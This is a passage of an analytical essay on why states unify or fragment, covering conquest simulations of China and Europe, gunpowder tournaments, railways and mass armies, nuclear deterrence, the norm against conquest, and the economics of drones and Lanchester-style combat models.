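Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested Diamond's argument by simulating 2,500 years of conquest. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk, and made each hexagon an independent polity in 1000 BC. In every five-year period, some hexagons come into conflict with a neighbour. The most fertile one always does, and one half as fertile does so half the time. If the two hexagons belong to different polities, i and j, the chance that i wins is

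πᵢ = Yᵢ / (Yᵢ + Yⱼ) × 1 / (1 + g)

Y is the total fertility of the land a polity holds, and g measures how rugged, hot or cold the harsher of the two hexagons is. The winner takes only the hexagon it fought over.

Suppose a polity with 30 units of fertile land fights one with 10. On flat ground with a mild climate, g is 0 and the larger polity wins 75 per cent of the time. On very rugged ground, where g is 2, two wars in three end without a winner, the larger polity wins 25 per cent of the time, and the smaller one wins 8 per cent.

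The first part of the formula is the contest function with m = 1. When rivals redivide everything after each war, m = 1 leaves their shares unchanged, but here it favours the larger polity, which on average wins three hexagons for each one it loses.

Other rules slow growth. Wars across the sea are rarer, and a polity can use only a third of the resources it holds overseas. Border hexagons can break away, especially where the terrain is harsh and the polity's frontier is long.

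Weapons never change in the simulation, and the same rules apply everywhere. Even so, in 30 runs, territorial concentration in China passed 0.5 after about 1,500 years and approached 1 by AD 1500, when it was still about 0.2 in western Europe. The table shows what happened when Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues removed parts of the geography.

| Removed from the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | China unifies and Europe stays divided |
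| Heat and cold as obstacles | China still unifies faster, but Europe ends up more united |
| All obstacles, including mountains and seas | China still unifies first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Differences in fertility | Almost the same as when nothing is removed |
| All obstacles and differences in fertility | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

The mountains alone or the farmland alone can produce the contrast between a unified China and a divided Europe. Most of China's mountains are in the south and west, away from the large fertile plain on the Yellow River. A state that united this plain had more resources than any neighbour. In Europe, the Alps and Pyrenees separate several regions of similar strength.

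The relative importance of mountains and farmland is less certain. An earlier abstract of *Fractured-Land and the Puzzle of Political Unification* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2019) called topography necessary but not sufficient, whereas the published paper calls it sufficient but not necessary.

The simulation also makes some large mistakes. It misses the Mongol Empire, and it initially put several large states in sub-Saharan Africa and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues got better results by allowing for tropical disease, Africa's relative isolation and the slow spread of maize. These changes are reasonable, but the researchers made them already knowing the historical outcome, so the better fit is only weak evidence for the model.

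In its results for southern Asia, large states regularly appear in northern India and the Middle East without any guns, which suggests that geography already favoured empires where the Mughals and Safavids built theirs. Guns did not remove geographical obstacles. Mughal armies marched into Ladakh and Tibet in 1679–1684, but a lack of fodder and food made permanent rule north of India very difficult.

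Giving one state a better army may also achieve little. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues gave Rome a military advantage in their model, no Roman Empire appeared. They got larger empires only by also making the land around the Mediterranean more fertile, and even these empires seldom extended beyond the Alps.

### Threats from one side or several

Ko and colleagues start with the outside threats that China and Europe faced. Before 1800, all the major invasions of China came from the north, where nomads on the Eurasian steppe could raid on horseback and retreat out of reach. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, including Vikings, Arabs and Magyars.

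In the model, a continent is a line with an enemy at one or both ends. Each state chooses where to put its capital and how large an army to have. The army weakens with the square of the distance from the capital, and its cost rises with the square of its size.

Suppose the continent yields 20 coins in taxes, and an army of strength M costs M²/100 coins. If stopping a single dangerous enemy at one end takes a strength of 40, an army based at that frontier costs 16 coins. An empire that rules the whole continent can pay for this, but a state with half the continent has only 10 coins and cannot.

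Now suppose there is a weaker enemy at each end, and stopping either one takes a strength of 10. An empire has to reach both ends from the middle. If its army loses 40 units of strength on the way, it must start with 50, which costs 25 coins, more than the empire has. Two states with capitals in the middle of their own halves have to reach only half as far. Their armies each lose 10 units, so each must start with 20, which costs 4 coins.

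An empire could instead keep an army at each end. Ko and colleagues argue that this rarely lasted, because an empire with two armies of similar strength tended to act like two states or split in two.

They tested the argument on records of nomad attacks in China between 220 BC and 1839. An additional attack was associated with a slightly lower chance that China was united in that decade. In the long run, each additional attack per decade was associated with a chance 6 to 8 percentage points higher. Both results make sense if invasions first destroy states and then give people a reason to unite. The data cover more than 200 decades, but only about ten dynasties ever controlled most or all of China, so there are far fewer independent cases than decades.

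The number of European states in Ko and colleagues' data rose from 61 in 900 to 114 in 1300, even though the Viking and Arab threats receded after the eleventh century. Ko and colleagues concede that their theory cannot explain this. They suggest that the early division gave city-states and the papacy time to become strong, and that these then stood in the way of any would-be emperor. If so, Europe had already been divided for several centuries when guns became able to break good walls.

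### Alliances against the strongest

Rivals can also stop a conqueror by allying against him, which political scientists call *balancing*. In 1536 Francis I of France allied with the Ottoman sultan Suleiman against Charles of Habsburg, although Francis was Catholic and Suleiman Muslim. Later coalitions fought Louis XIV and Napoleon. Balancing can work only while the other states together are stronger than the largest one. If three states have 60, 25 and 15 units of strength, the two smaller ones will probably lose even if they ally, and each may do better by submitting early on good terms, which is called *bandwagoning*.

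In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), the political scientist Victoria Hui compared Europe, which stayed divided, with ancient China, which Qin unified. Ancient China also had many states that fought each other for centuries and formed alliances against the strongest. But Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals, and attacked its rivals one at a time. The last of them, Qi, stood aside while Qin conquered the others, and surrendered in 221 BC with little fighting.

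Hui also gives weight to how rulers raised their armies. Qin conscripted its farmers, registered their land and ruled them through its own officials, so its conquests added to its strength. European kings more often hired mercenaries, borrowed money and sold offices, which weakened them as their wars went on. Philip II of Spain, Charles's son, repeatedly defaulted on his debts. On Hui's account, neither China's unification nor Europe's continued division was inevitable.

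Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think that geography made it hard for China's smaller states to stay independent. In the third century, the southern states of Wu and Shu held out together against Wei in the north, but only until Wei could draw on the full resources of the northern plain. The researchers also note that other Chinese states adopted reforms like Qin's, so the reforms alone can't explain why Qin won.

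Their simulation does not settle the matter, because its polities cannot make alliances. Unification also starts in north-west China, where Qin had its base, only when they add the steppe and the rich soils nearby to the basic version. Geography probably made China easier to unite, while Qin's diplomacy helped decide who united it and when.

### Hoffman's tournament

Guns might still have helped one European king conquer the rest if he could have kept the best ones to himself, but gunsmiths moved from country to country, and governments bought abroad when prices at home were high. If both rivals' guns become twice as effective, each has the same chance of winning as before, whatever the value of m.

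Hoffman calls the resulting competition a *tournament*. Rulers fight repeatedly for valuable prizes such as territory and glory. The more they spend, the more their gunsmiths and officers learn. The guns keep improving, but no ruler stays ahead for long because rivals copy whatever works.

The tournament requires frequent wars and rulers who spend heavily on them, rely on gunpowder rather than older weapons, and can easily adopt improvements. The rivals must also be fairly similar, or the weaker one won't fight.

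Suppose two rulers compete for a prize of 100 at m = 1, and each must first pay 10 for a modern army and the offices to fund it. If soldiers cost both rulers the same, each expects to gain 25 from the contest, or 15 after the fixed cost, so both take part. But if soldiers cost one ruler three times as much, he expects to gain only about 6 from the contest, less than the fixed cost, so he stays out. There is then no war, and neither ruler improves his guns.

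These conditions help explain why other skilled users of guns fell behind. Japanese soldiers discovered volley fire, in which ranks of musketeers take turns to shoot, at about the same time as Europeans, but Japan's wars mostly ended when it was unified around 1600. China fought often, but its nomad enemies had no towns for siege guns to attack. China's rulers also spent less. In 1750 they collected about 12 grams of silver per person in taxes, compared with a European average of 58, according to Ko and colleagues. The Ottomans still made good artillery in the sixteenth century, although Venetian founders who examined guns captured at the Battle of Lepanto thought the metal too poor to reuse as it was.

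Hoffman (2006), in *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest of the Globe?*, used the prices of English and French weapons to look for effects of the tournament. After allowing for the cost of labour and materials, he estimated that productivity in making most of them grew by more than 0.5 per cent a year, and by 0.9 per cent for artillery in late medieval England. Long-run growth elsewhere before the Industrial Revolution was usually no more than 0.1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent a year, the same labour and materials would produce about 65 per cent more guns after a century. These estimates compare only the earliest and latest prices available, so an unusual price in either year could distort them. Comparing weapons with similar civilian goods, such as spades and nails, avoids some of this problem but has other biases.

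The tournament explains how guns could improve for centuries without giving any one state control of Europe, but not why Europe had many similar rivals to begin with. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' model produces a divided Europe without the tournament, so the tournament may be largely a result of the division.

### How far guns could push states to grow

Guns are more useful for explaining changes within a region than differences between regions. Europe's mountains were the same in 1700 as in 1400, so they can't explain why territorial concentration rose after 1490, but more expensive warfare might. It can't explain why Europe remained more divided than China, though, because both had guns.

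Russia and France show how much a state's expansion depended on its neighbours. Russia began its conquest of Siberia in the late sixteenth century, after acquiring guns, and reached the Pacific within about sixty years. Siberia's peoples were few and scattered, most of them had no guns, and no coalition of great powers came to their aid. Louis XIV had far more soldiers and much better artillery than the Russians in Siberia, but his neighbours had similar weapons and allied against him. After half a century of wars, he had moved parts of France's northern and eastern borders outwards, mostly by less than 150 kilometres.

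## Railways, nuclear weapons and the growing number of states since 1945

Louis XIV could not have fed a much larger army than the one he had. The horses that pulled wagons of food and ammunition had to eat too, so armies mostly lived off the land they marched through. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue that railways lifted this limit in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made very large armies less useful in the late twentieth.

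### Armies of millions

Their data cover thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table uses only the years in which those powers were at war.

| Century | Average forces | Largest forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 362,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 732,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 2,000,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 12,500,000 | 3.4% |

The great powers' forces grew fivefold between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, but the share of their people under arms hardly changed. Their armies were larger mostly because they had more people, partly because small powers such as Sweden and the Dutch Republic had dropped out of the group. In the twentieth century the share under arms doubled. France had more than five million men under arms in 1918, over 15 per cent of its population.

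Railways first played a large part in a war in 1859, when France fought Austria in Italy. Onorato and colleagues compared each country's wartime forces before and after that date and found that they grew by about two million, and that the share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points. They found no reliable change after 1789, which counts against the common view that the nationalism of the French Revolution created the mass army. Even in France, the army of 1794 was only twice as large as the peak of 1747, while the army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's in 1812.

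Onorato and colleagues also used the length of each country's railways, because a date alone can't show which of a period's many changes mattered. Every extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after allowing for population, income, literacy and democracy. In a wider sample of 60 countries, the figure was only 7,000 to 11,000. The link could arise because states planning wars built more track, but they cite research showing that governments under threat tended to nationalise their railways without building more. They also point out that Britain's navy, which did not need trains, grew by a little over 150 per cent between 1813 and 1917, while its army grew by 1,231 per cent. The evidence that railways enlarged armies is good, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

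The evidence on long-range weapons is much weaker. Wartime forces were about 1.2 million soldiers smaller after 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became accurate. With the same controls for population and other factors, acquiring cruise missiles was associated with a fall of 3.3 to 3.7 million soldiers, which is more than the average great power had under arms in a twentieth-century war. The relationship disappears when the two world wars are excluded. Counting nuclear weapons instead of cruise missiles gives similar results, so the data can't separate the effects of precision, the bomb and the absence of a third world war. There is some direct evidence of the mechanism, however. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would ruin their plan to push a mass army west across Europe.

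Railways probably made a large population more useful in war. Suppose the land around a battlefield can feed 100,000 men, and two countries, one of 5 million people and one of 40 million, each have 2 per cent of their people under arms. The small country has 100,000 soldiers and the large one has 800,000, but neither can bring more than 100,000 to the battlefield. If railways can supply two million men there and each country calls up 10 per cent of its people, the small country can bring 500,000 and the large one two million. The small country's army is five times as large as before, but it is now outnumbered four to one. Onorato and colleagues measured the size of armies but not who won, so their results don't show how often large countries used this advantage.

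### Railways and the unification of Germany and Italy

Europe had about sixty states in 1816 and about a third as many in 1914, according to Cederman, Girardin and colleagues in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*. Much of the fall came from the unification of Italy and Germany between 1859 and 1871, when armies were beginning to travel by train.

The German case fits the military argument fairly well. In 1866 Prussia used five railway lines to bring its armies to the Austrian border, while Austria had one. French observers partly blamed Prussia's better railways for France's defeat in 1870–71. But in 1866 the Prussians also had a breech-loading rifle that fired several times faster than the Austrians' muzzle-loaders. Most German states had belonged to a customs union under Prussian leadership since 1834, so they had economic as well as military reasons to unite.

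Italy fits this pattern less well. French troops who arrived partly by rail helped Piedmont take Lombardy from Austria in 1859. The next year, Garibaldi landed with about a thousand volunteers and began the campaign that brought down the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies, the most populous state in Italy. The kingdom had very few railways, and its army was many times larger than his.

Nationalism explains both cases at least as well as transport does. *Nationalism and the Puzzle of Reversing State Size* (Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the desire to unite people of one nation enlarged states in the nineteenth century. Railways may have strengthened that desire, since they tied distant communities together, as Onorato and colleagues noted in an earlier draft. But when the rulers of multi-ethnic empires used better communications to impose one language or administration, they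 often provoked revolts. Belgium had one of the densest railway networks in the world but stayed small and independent, under a guarantee that the great powers had signed in 1839.

### Counting states since 1945

UN membership has grown from 51 founders to 193 states, according to the United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record*, but the number of independent states has grown more slowly. The United Nations' list of admissions shows that the founders included Ukraine and Byelorussia, which were parts of the Soviet Union, and India, which Britain still ruled. Sweden, Switzerland, Ireland, Portugal and the defeated Axis powers were not founders. Correcting for these differences gives about 65 independent states in 1945, so the number has roughly tripled.

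Much of the growth in the number of states came in two waves. Seventeen states joined the United Nations in 1960, all but one of them African. Another 26 joined between 1991 and 1993, and 18 of these had been parts of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia. Mergers were rare. Egypt and Syria united in 1958 and separated three years later, Tanganyika and Zanzibar formed Tanzania in 1964, and the two Yemens and the two Germanies each united in 1990.

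Some counts that go back further leave many states out. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) includes a state before 1920 only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France, which excludes much of the non-European world. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, also accepted states that had signed certain treaties with Britain or France. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) describes a rival dataset of 482 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2016. European empires conquered many of the states missing from the older lists, so part of the increase since 1945 came from states regaining an independence that those lists never recorded.

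The average size of states has followed a similar path. *The Incredible Shrinking State* (Lake and O'Mahony, 2004) found that it nearly doubled between 1816 and 1876 and then shrank over the twentieth century. Cederman and colleagues put the decline at about half. These figures leave out colonies, which makes the fall look smaller than it was. If a country of 300 units frees ten colonies of 100 units each, the average size falls from 1,300 to 118 when colonies are counted, but only from 300 to 118 when they aren't.

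Major weapons became much more expensive over the same period. An American P-51 fighter cost about $51,000 in 1945, or less than a million dollars today, and an F-35A costs around $80 million. Bean's argument implies that the minimum viable size of a state should have risen. Yet Nauru and Tuvalu are independent countries with roughly 10,000 people each, and neither has an army.

### Nuclear weapons and guarantees

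One explanation is that nuclear weapons allowed states to be safe without being large. A nuclear force is expensive to acquire, as a siege train was, but a state that can already destroy ten of its enemy's cities gains little from being able to destroy a hundred. French strategists in the 1960s therefore thought France needed only to threaten the Soviet Union with more damage than conquering France would be worth.

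Building nuclear weapons has also taken fewer resources than people expected in 1945. Nine states now have them, including Israel, with about ten million people, and North Korea, with about 26 million and a very poor economy. Nobody has conquered any of the nine. But deterrence protects a state's existence better than the territory it holds. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli-held territory in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

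States without nuclear weapons can rely on an ally's. Iceland was a founding member of NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and it has never had a standing army. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, joined after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, none of which promised to fight for it.

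Nuclear guarantees explain why small European states have been safe better than they explain why the number of states grew. Most of the countries that became independent in Africa and Asia never had a firm promise of protection from a nuclear power, and they survived too. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 despite having the world's largest nuclear arsenal, because nuclear weapons are of almost no use against provinces that want to leave.

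The end of the Cold War removed a reason for states to stay together. Spolaore argues that unions weaken as outside threats recede. This fits Czechoslovakia, whose two halves separated peacefully at the start of 1993.

### The norm against conquest

Fazal's 2007 book *State Death* studies the states that have disappeared since 1816. Most were eliminated by force, nearly all of them before 1945. States between two rivals were especially likely to disappear, because each rival feared the other would take them first. Fazal attributes the decline after 1945 to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and sometimes enforced. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition expelled it within seven months.

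Very weak states provide some of the best evidence for the norm. Somalia had no working central government for most of the 1990s, and none of its neighbours annexed it. Several African armies occupied parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 1998 and 2003, but none formally changed its borders. Both countries kept their territory without a nuclear guarantee or much of a defence budget.

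The norm against conquest mainly protects a state's existence. Strong states have continued to overthrow foreign governments, and Fazal thinks this partly replaced conquest. A small state may therefore remain formally independent while a stronger one chooses its rulers.

The effect of the norm is also hard to separate from the effect of conquest becoming less worthwhile. Holding a country became harder as more people acquired rifles, a national identity and experience of organising against a foreign ruler. France won most of its battles in Algeria between 1954 and 1962 and still had to leave. Rulers who expect this may give up conquest for largely practical reasons.

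### Trade, decolonisation and nationalism

Alesina and Spolaore argue that freer trade also reduces the disadvantages of being a small state. Singapore became independent from Malaysia in 1965 with about two million people and very little land, and grew rich through foreign trade. Lake and O'Mahony suggest that economic liberalism may have allowed small, centrally governed democracies to prosper in the twentieth century, but conclude that no single variable fully explains the trend.

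The timing suggests that trade did more to help small states survive than to create them. Several new states appeared in Europe after 1918, shortly before world trade collapsed in the 1930s. Many former colonies restricted imports in the 1960s and 1970s to build up their own industries, so they were not relying on the world market in place of a home market.

Decolonisation accounts directly for much more of the increase. According to the encyclopedia entry *Membership*, the great majority of the 140 states that joined the UN between 1945 and 2006 were former colonies. Empires gave up these colonies because two world wars had exhausted Britain and France, both superpowers opposed European colonial rule, and nationalist movements made that rule expensive to maintain.

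*Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size* (Müller-Crepon, Girardin and Cederman, 2023) compares maps of ethnic groups with maps of state borders since the nineteenth century. States that contained many ethnic groups tended to shrink, and states whose dominant group also lived across the border were more likely to expand. The first effect has been stronger, so on balance nationalism has made states smaller. This fits the breakup of the Habsburg Empire, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. It fits Africa less well, because most of the new states there kept colonial borders that cut across ethnic groups. African nationalists cared more about ending foreign rule than about matching states to ethnic groups.

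Nationalism and decolonisation therefore best explain why so many states formed, while the norm, the guarantees and trade better explain why so few have disappeared. Expensive weapons kept small states from becoming great powers, but great powers seldom used those weapons to absorb small states.

### Two forecasts made from weapons

George Orwell and *The Sovereign Individual* made opposite predictions about the future of states, based on the weapons and tools of their time. Both were largely wrong about the number of states.

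In his essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published on 19 October 1945, Orwell argued that expensive weapons such as tanks and battleships generally favour the strong, while a cheap one such as the rifle "gives claws to the weak", as long as there is no answer to it. He gathered that the atomic bomb was so expensive that only three or four countries could make it. He therefore expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world, avoid using the bomb against each other, and threaten everyone who couldn't retaliate. The people they ruled would lose all power to revolt.

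Orwell was right about the most important military question, because the two superpowers never fought each other directly. His phrase for their relationship, a "cold war", became its name. His guess that China would dominate a third bloc in East Asia was also a good one for 1945.

Orwell was wrong about what would happen to everyone else. The number of independent states tripled, and people in Algeria, Vietnam and Angola drove out richer powers, often with cheap rifles. His rule allowed for this, since he wrote that a way of fighting that didn't need heavy industry might reverse the trend. But he seems to have underestimated how well old weapons would still work for people who only had to make foreign rule too expensive. Nuclear weapons also don't help a state collect taxes from a city. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013), he foresaw no better than anyone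 else in 1945 what would happen when a super-state collapsed.

James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, published *The Sovereign Individual* in 1997. They accepted that gunpowder had favoured large states, but argued that computing would do the opposite. They predicted that encryption would let people keep wealth where no government could seize it, that small groups would be able to attack large ones, and that states would lose their tax revenue. Rich individuals would then choose among many small jurisdictions competing to attract them.

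Some of the technology described in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997) now exists. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, resembles the book's private digital money, and criminal gangs have used ransomware to extort money from hospitals and city governments. But governments in rich countries still collect about a third of national income in taxes, much as they did in 1997, and computers have helped them do it. Since 2017, tax authorities in many countries have automatically exchanged details of foreigners' bank accounts, which makes it harder to hide money abroad.

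Large states have not broken up either. The UN has gained eight members since 1997, but five of them, including Switzerland and Tonga, were already independent. The other three are Timor-Leste, Montenegro and South Sudan. Kosovo is also independent but is not a member. None of these four owes its independence to encryption. Voters in Scotland, which is much richer and has good internet access, rejected independence in 2014.

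Davidson and Rees-Mogg's forecast could still come true. But so far they have made the same mistake as Orwell, though they predicted the opposite outcome. They assumed that a change in the cost of force or protection would change the number of states, without asking whether governments could use the same technology or whether people wanted new borders.

### Attempts at conquest since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had about nine times Ukraine's economic output and more than three times its population. That September it claimed to annex four Ukrainian provinces, none of which it fully controlled. In 2025 it held about a fifth of the country, and Ukraine was still independent. Ukrainians fought much harder than most foreign governments had expected and used cheap drones very effectively. But they also depended on weapons and money from larger states, so Ukraine's survival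 is poor evidence that a country of its size could now hold off Russia alone.

The war shows that the norm can fail to prevent an invasion and still make conquest harder. In October 2022, 143 UN members voted to condemn the annexations, and five voted against. Many also imposed sanctions or sent arms, though many other countries went on trading with Russia. Cederman and colleagues think the norm still holds in most places, but that nationalist leaders are putting it under increasing pressure, especially since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Shortly before that, he had refused to rule out using force to get Greenland, a territory of Denmark, which is a NATO ally. If small states' safety depends on the United States opposing conquest, a change in American policy could affect them as much as a new weapon.

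Polities that other states don't recognise have much less protection. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, had governed itself and kept its own army for about thirty years. Azerbaijan attacked it on 19 September 2023 and forced it to surrender within a day. Nearly all of its roughly 100,000 people fled to Armenia, and its government dissolved itself at the start of 2024. Nagorno-Karabakh was never a UN member, so the number of members stayed at 193.

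## Drones, software and the advantage of size in war today

Ukraine has the world's 57th-largest economy, but it can afford to build four million drones a year, according to Davis. That is about 11,000 a day, or eleven per kilometre of the roughly 1,000-kilometre front. Armies use them up almost as fast. As early as 2023, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

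Cannon raised the minimum viable size because the smallest useful siege train or bastioned fortress cost more than a small town had. Drones are cheap, but that alone doesn't settle whether they help small powers. The *entry cost* is the price of the smallest useful force, and the *unit cost* is the price of each additional weapon. *Production scale* is how much cheaper or better weapons become when a state makes many of them. All three are separate from decisiveness, the exponent m in the contest formula. A drone can have a low unit cost even if the software that gets it past enemy jamming is expensive.

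### The cost of doing damage and the cost of being safe

Many of Ukraine's drones are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers into a target by watching video from the drone's camera. For the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, an army can buy more than 130 of them, and they fly over four times as far. Davis calculates that if only one drone in ten succeeds, they still do 13 times as much damage for the same money. This somewhat overstates the drones' advantage because it assumes that a drone does as much damage as a Javelin, though it also assumes that every Javelin hits.

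The Houthis, an armed movement that controls part of Yemen, have used drones costing between $2,000 and $20,000 to attack ships in the Red Sea. The missiles that the American navy fires at drones cost about $2 million each. Davis compares the drones with an American interceptor that costs more than $15 million, but that missile is designed to hit ballistic missiles in space. According to Davis, the United States spent $5 billion in a year without measurably reducing the cost of the attacks to world shipping, while the Houthis collected an estimated $180 million a month in protection fees. Much like the fire-boats in the earlier example, the drones can force a much richer power to spend heavily, though they can't defend Yemen's ports against American bombers. The Houthis didn't bear the whole entry cost, however, since most of their drones were made in Iran.

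Defending territory against air attack is still expensive. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) concluded that armed drones weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off can't regularly defeat a state that links many radars, missiles, guns and fighters into one system. Many analysts had thought these drones could slip past air defences because they were small, slow and low-flying. Calcara and colleagues found that size matters less than analysts supposed, and that the drones aren't small anyway. The Turkish TB2 has a wingspan of 12 metres, against 9.5 for an F-16 fighter. Radar operators can adjust their filters to detect slow aircraft, and a radar raised on a mast or carried by a plane can detect low-flying ones.

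Large drones have succeeded mostly against weak air defences. In Libya in 2019, one side's Chinese-made drones flew almost freely until Turkey gave the other side two batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, which soon shot them down. In 2020 Azerbaijan's drones destroyed much of Armenia's army, but Armenia's air defences were obsolete and Turkish jammers had blinded its radars. Ukraine lost eight or nine of its roughly 20 TB2 drones early in the Russian invasion, and a Ukrainian pilot called them "almost useless" once Russia had organised its air defences. Another pilot, quoted in Lawfare, put the chance of a large American drone being shot down at 90 per cent.

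Marchetti, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that drones need costly equipment and trained operators, and that drone warfare is very expensive for anyone who fails to master it. A small state that can't afford a modern air-defence system may therefore be worse off than before, because its neighbour no longer needs an expensive air force to exploit the gap.

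There is firm evidence that the entry cost of doing damage has fallen. Calcara and colleagues give fairly good evidence that the entry cost of safety against large drones has not, but they left out small drones, which make up nearly all of Ukraine's production. Doing damage is also different from conquering territory. Amos Fox, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, argues that drones have been strategically irrelevant in Ukraine and Gaza because they can't take ground, hold it or seal a border. That goes too far, since drones can stop an enemy from taking ground, but he is right that they can't occupy it.

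### Three times the numbers against nine times the quality

A lower unit cost lets a state replace a few excellent weapons with many adequate ones. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) used Lanchester's square law to examine when this is worthwhile in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation report. As a historical example, they estimate that the Me 262, a German jet of the Second World War, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang, a propeller fighter, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to match the jets.

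They apply the same arithmetic to a future battle between 300 superb aircraft and 950 cheaper ones. The strengths are 9 × 300², or 810,000, and 950², or 902,500, so the cheaper force wins with about 304 aircraft left. They also estimate that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58. If each of the 300 cost as much as a J-20 and each of the 950 as much as the robotic fighter, the larger force would cost about a third less.

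The conclusion depends heavily on the square law. Under the linear law, the cheap side would need 2,700 aircraft to match the 300, at nearly twice the cost. With only 950, it would lose all of them and destroy about 106 of the enemy. Horwood, MacKay and Price found that past air campaigns did not follow the square law, so the linear case is worth taking seriously. Real Mustang pilots also caught many of the jets taking off or landing, when speed was no help, instead of only outshooting them. This took both numbers and good information.

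Unit costs have clearly fallen, but for everyone. If two states can both buy cheap aircraft, the one with five times the budget can buy five times as many, which makes it 25 times as strong under the square law. Cheap weapons help a small power against a large one that still buys expensive weapons, but this advantage may not last. One of the RAND report's main recommendations to the American military is to make more use of mass.

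### Why gathering troops has become dangerous

Davis argues that the square law now applies to only part of the battlefield. Lanchester's equations describe continuous fire, in which thousands of bullets each do a little damage. Missiles and drones arrive in bursts, or *salvos*. One hit is usually enough, and the defender can shoot some of them down. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes wrote separate equations for this kind of fighting.

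Suppose that A attacking ships each fire α well-aimed missiles at B defending ships. Each defender can shoot down z missiles, and it takes h hits to put one out of action. The number of defenders lost to one salvo is

(αA − zB) / h

or none if the result is negative. Take three small boats that fire four missiles each at two large ships, which can each shoot down four and survive one hit but not two. Eight of the twelve missiles fail, four hit, and both ships are lost. Two boats would have achieved nothing, because the ships could have stopped all eight of their missiles. If the large ships had fired first, with eight missiles each, the boats would probably not have survived to reply.

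In this kind of fighting, finding the enemy first can matter more than having the stronger fleet. Hughes concluded that navies should avoid concentrating on a few capable ships, although he had set out to show the opposite. When one salvo can destroy several ships, keeping them together lets the enemy destroy them all at once. Keeping ships together is a disadvantage only when striking power exceeds defences, and four large ships sailing together could have stopped all twelve missiles.

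Davis thinks drones have created a wide zone on land where Hughes's reasoning applies. He calculates that one drone operator could attack an approaching tank six times before it came close enough to fire back. FPV drones reportedly caused half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks, which are among its most modern. But an army still needs many soldiers in one place to capture a village. It must first blind or destroy the enemy's drones, then gather quickly, take the village, and scatter before the drones return.

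Drones may also fill gaps in a defender's line. In one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, an attacker concentrates its forces at a few points on a long front, while the defender spreads out evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come. In their example, the front has ten points, and the attacker needs twice the defender's numbers to break through at any one. About 60 per cent of the attackers get through if each army is large enough to fill two of the points completely, but none do if each is large enough to fill five. The model leaves out much that matters, but if cheap drones can stand in for soldiers along a front, a state with few people and a long border has less to fear from a rival that buys just as many.

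Deception could further weaken the advantage of size. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report proposes AI systems that hide real forces by managing decoys, false radio traffic and the timing of movements. A side that hides its forces well could confuse a much richer opponent, because no amount of computing can guarantee that data from many sensors will be combined quickly.

This suggests that land war has become less decisive, at least for an attacker trying to take territory. Russia has had far more people and money than Ukraine and has gained ground slowly. I put only moderate weight on this, because it rests mostly on one war and Ukraine has had a lot of foreign help. Slow wars also favour whoever can replace losses for longest, as at Kursk. Davis cites the researcher Jack Watling's view that automation does not make armies smaller, since drones need operators, mechanics and recovery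 teams, so a large population is still useful.

### Factories, software and the speed of adaptation

Drones are cheap partly because civilian factories have made their parts in enormous numbers. According to Davis, a satellite-navigation receiver now costs about a thousandth of what it did in 1980. One Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 drones a month, while the whole United States makes about 50,000 standard artillery shells. Davis asks what would happen if China decided to mass-produce military drones. Ukraine and Russia already depend heavily on Chinese parts, so a small state that seems able to arm itself may depend on a larger one's willingness to sell it parts.

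Drone software also has to keep changing. In Ukraine, engineers on each side often counter the other's latest jamming or guidance method in less than twelve weeks. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, describes this as a continuing competition rather than a one-sided revolution. Each software update costs about the same whether a state builds a thousand drones or a million. Suppose an update costs $10 million and each drone costs $500 in parts. A state that builds a million drones before the next update pays $510 for each, while one that builds 10,000 pays $1,500. Larger forces also collect more video for training the AI that recognises targets.

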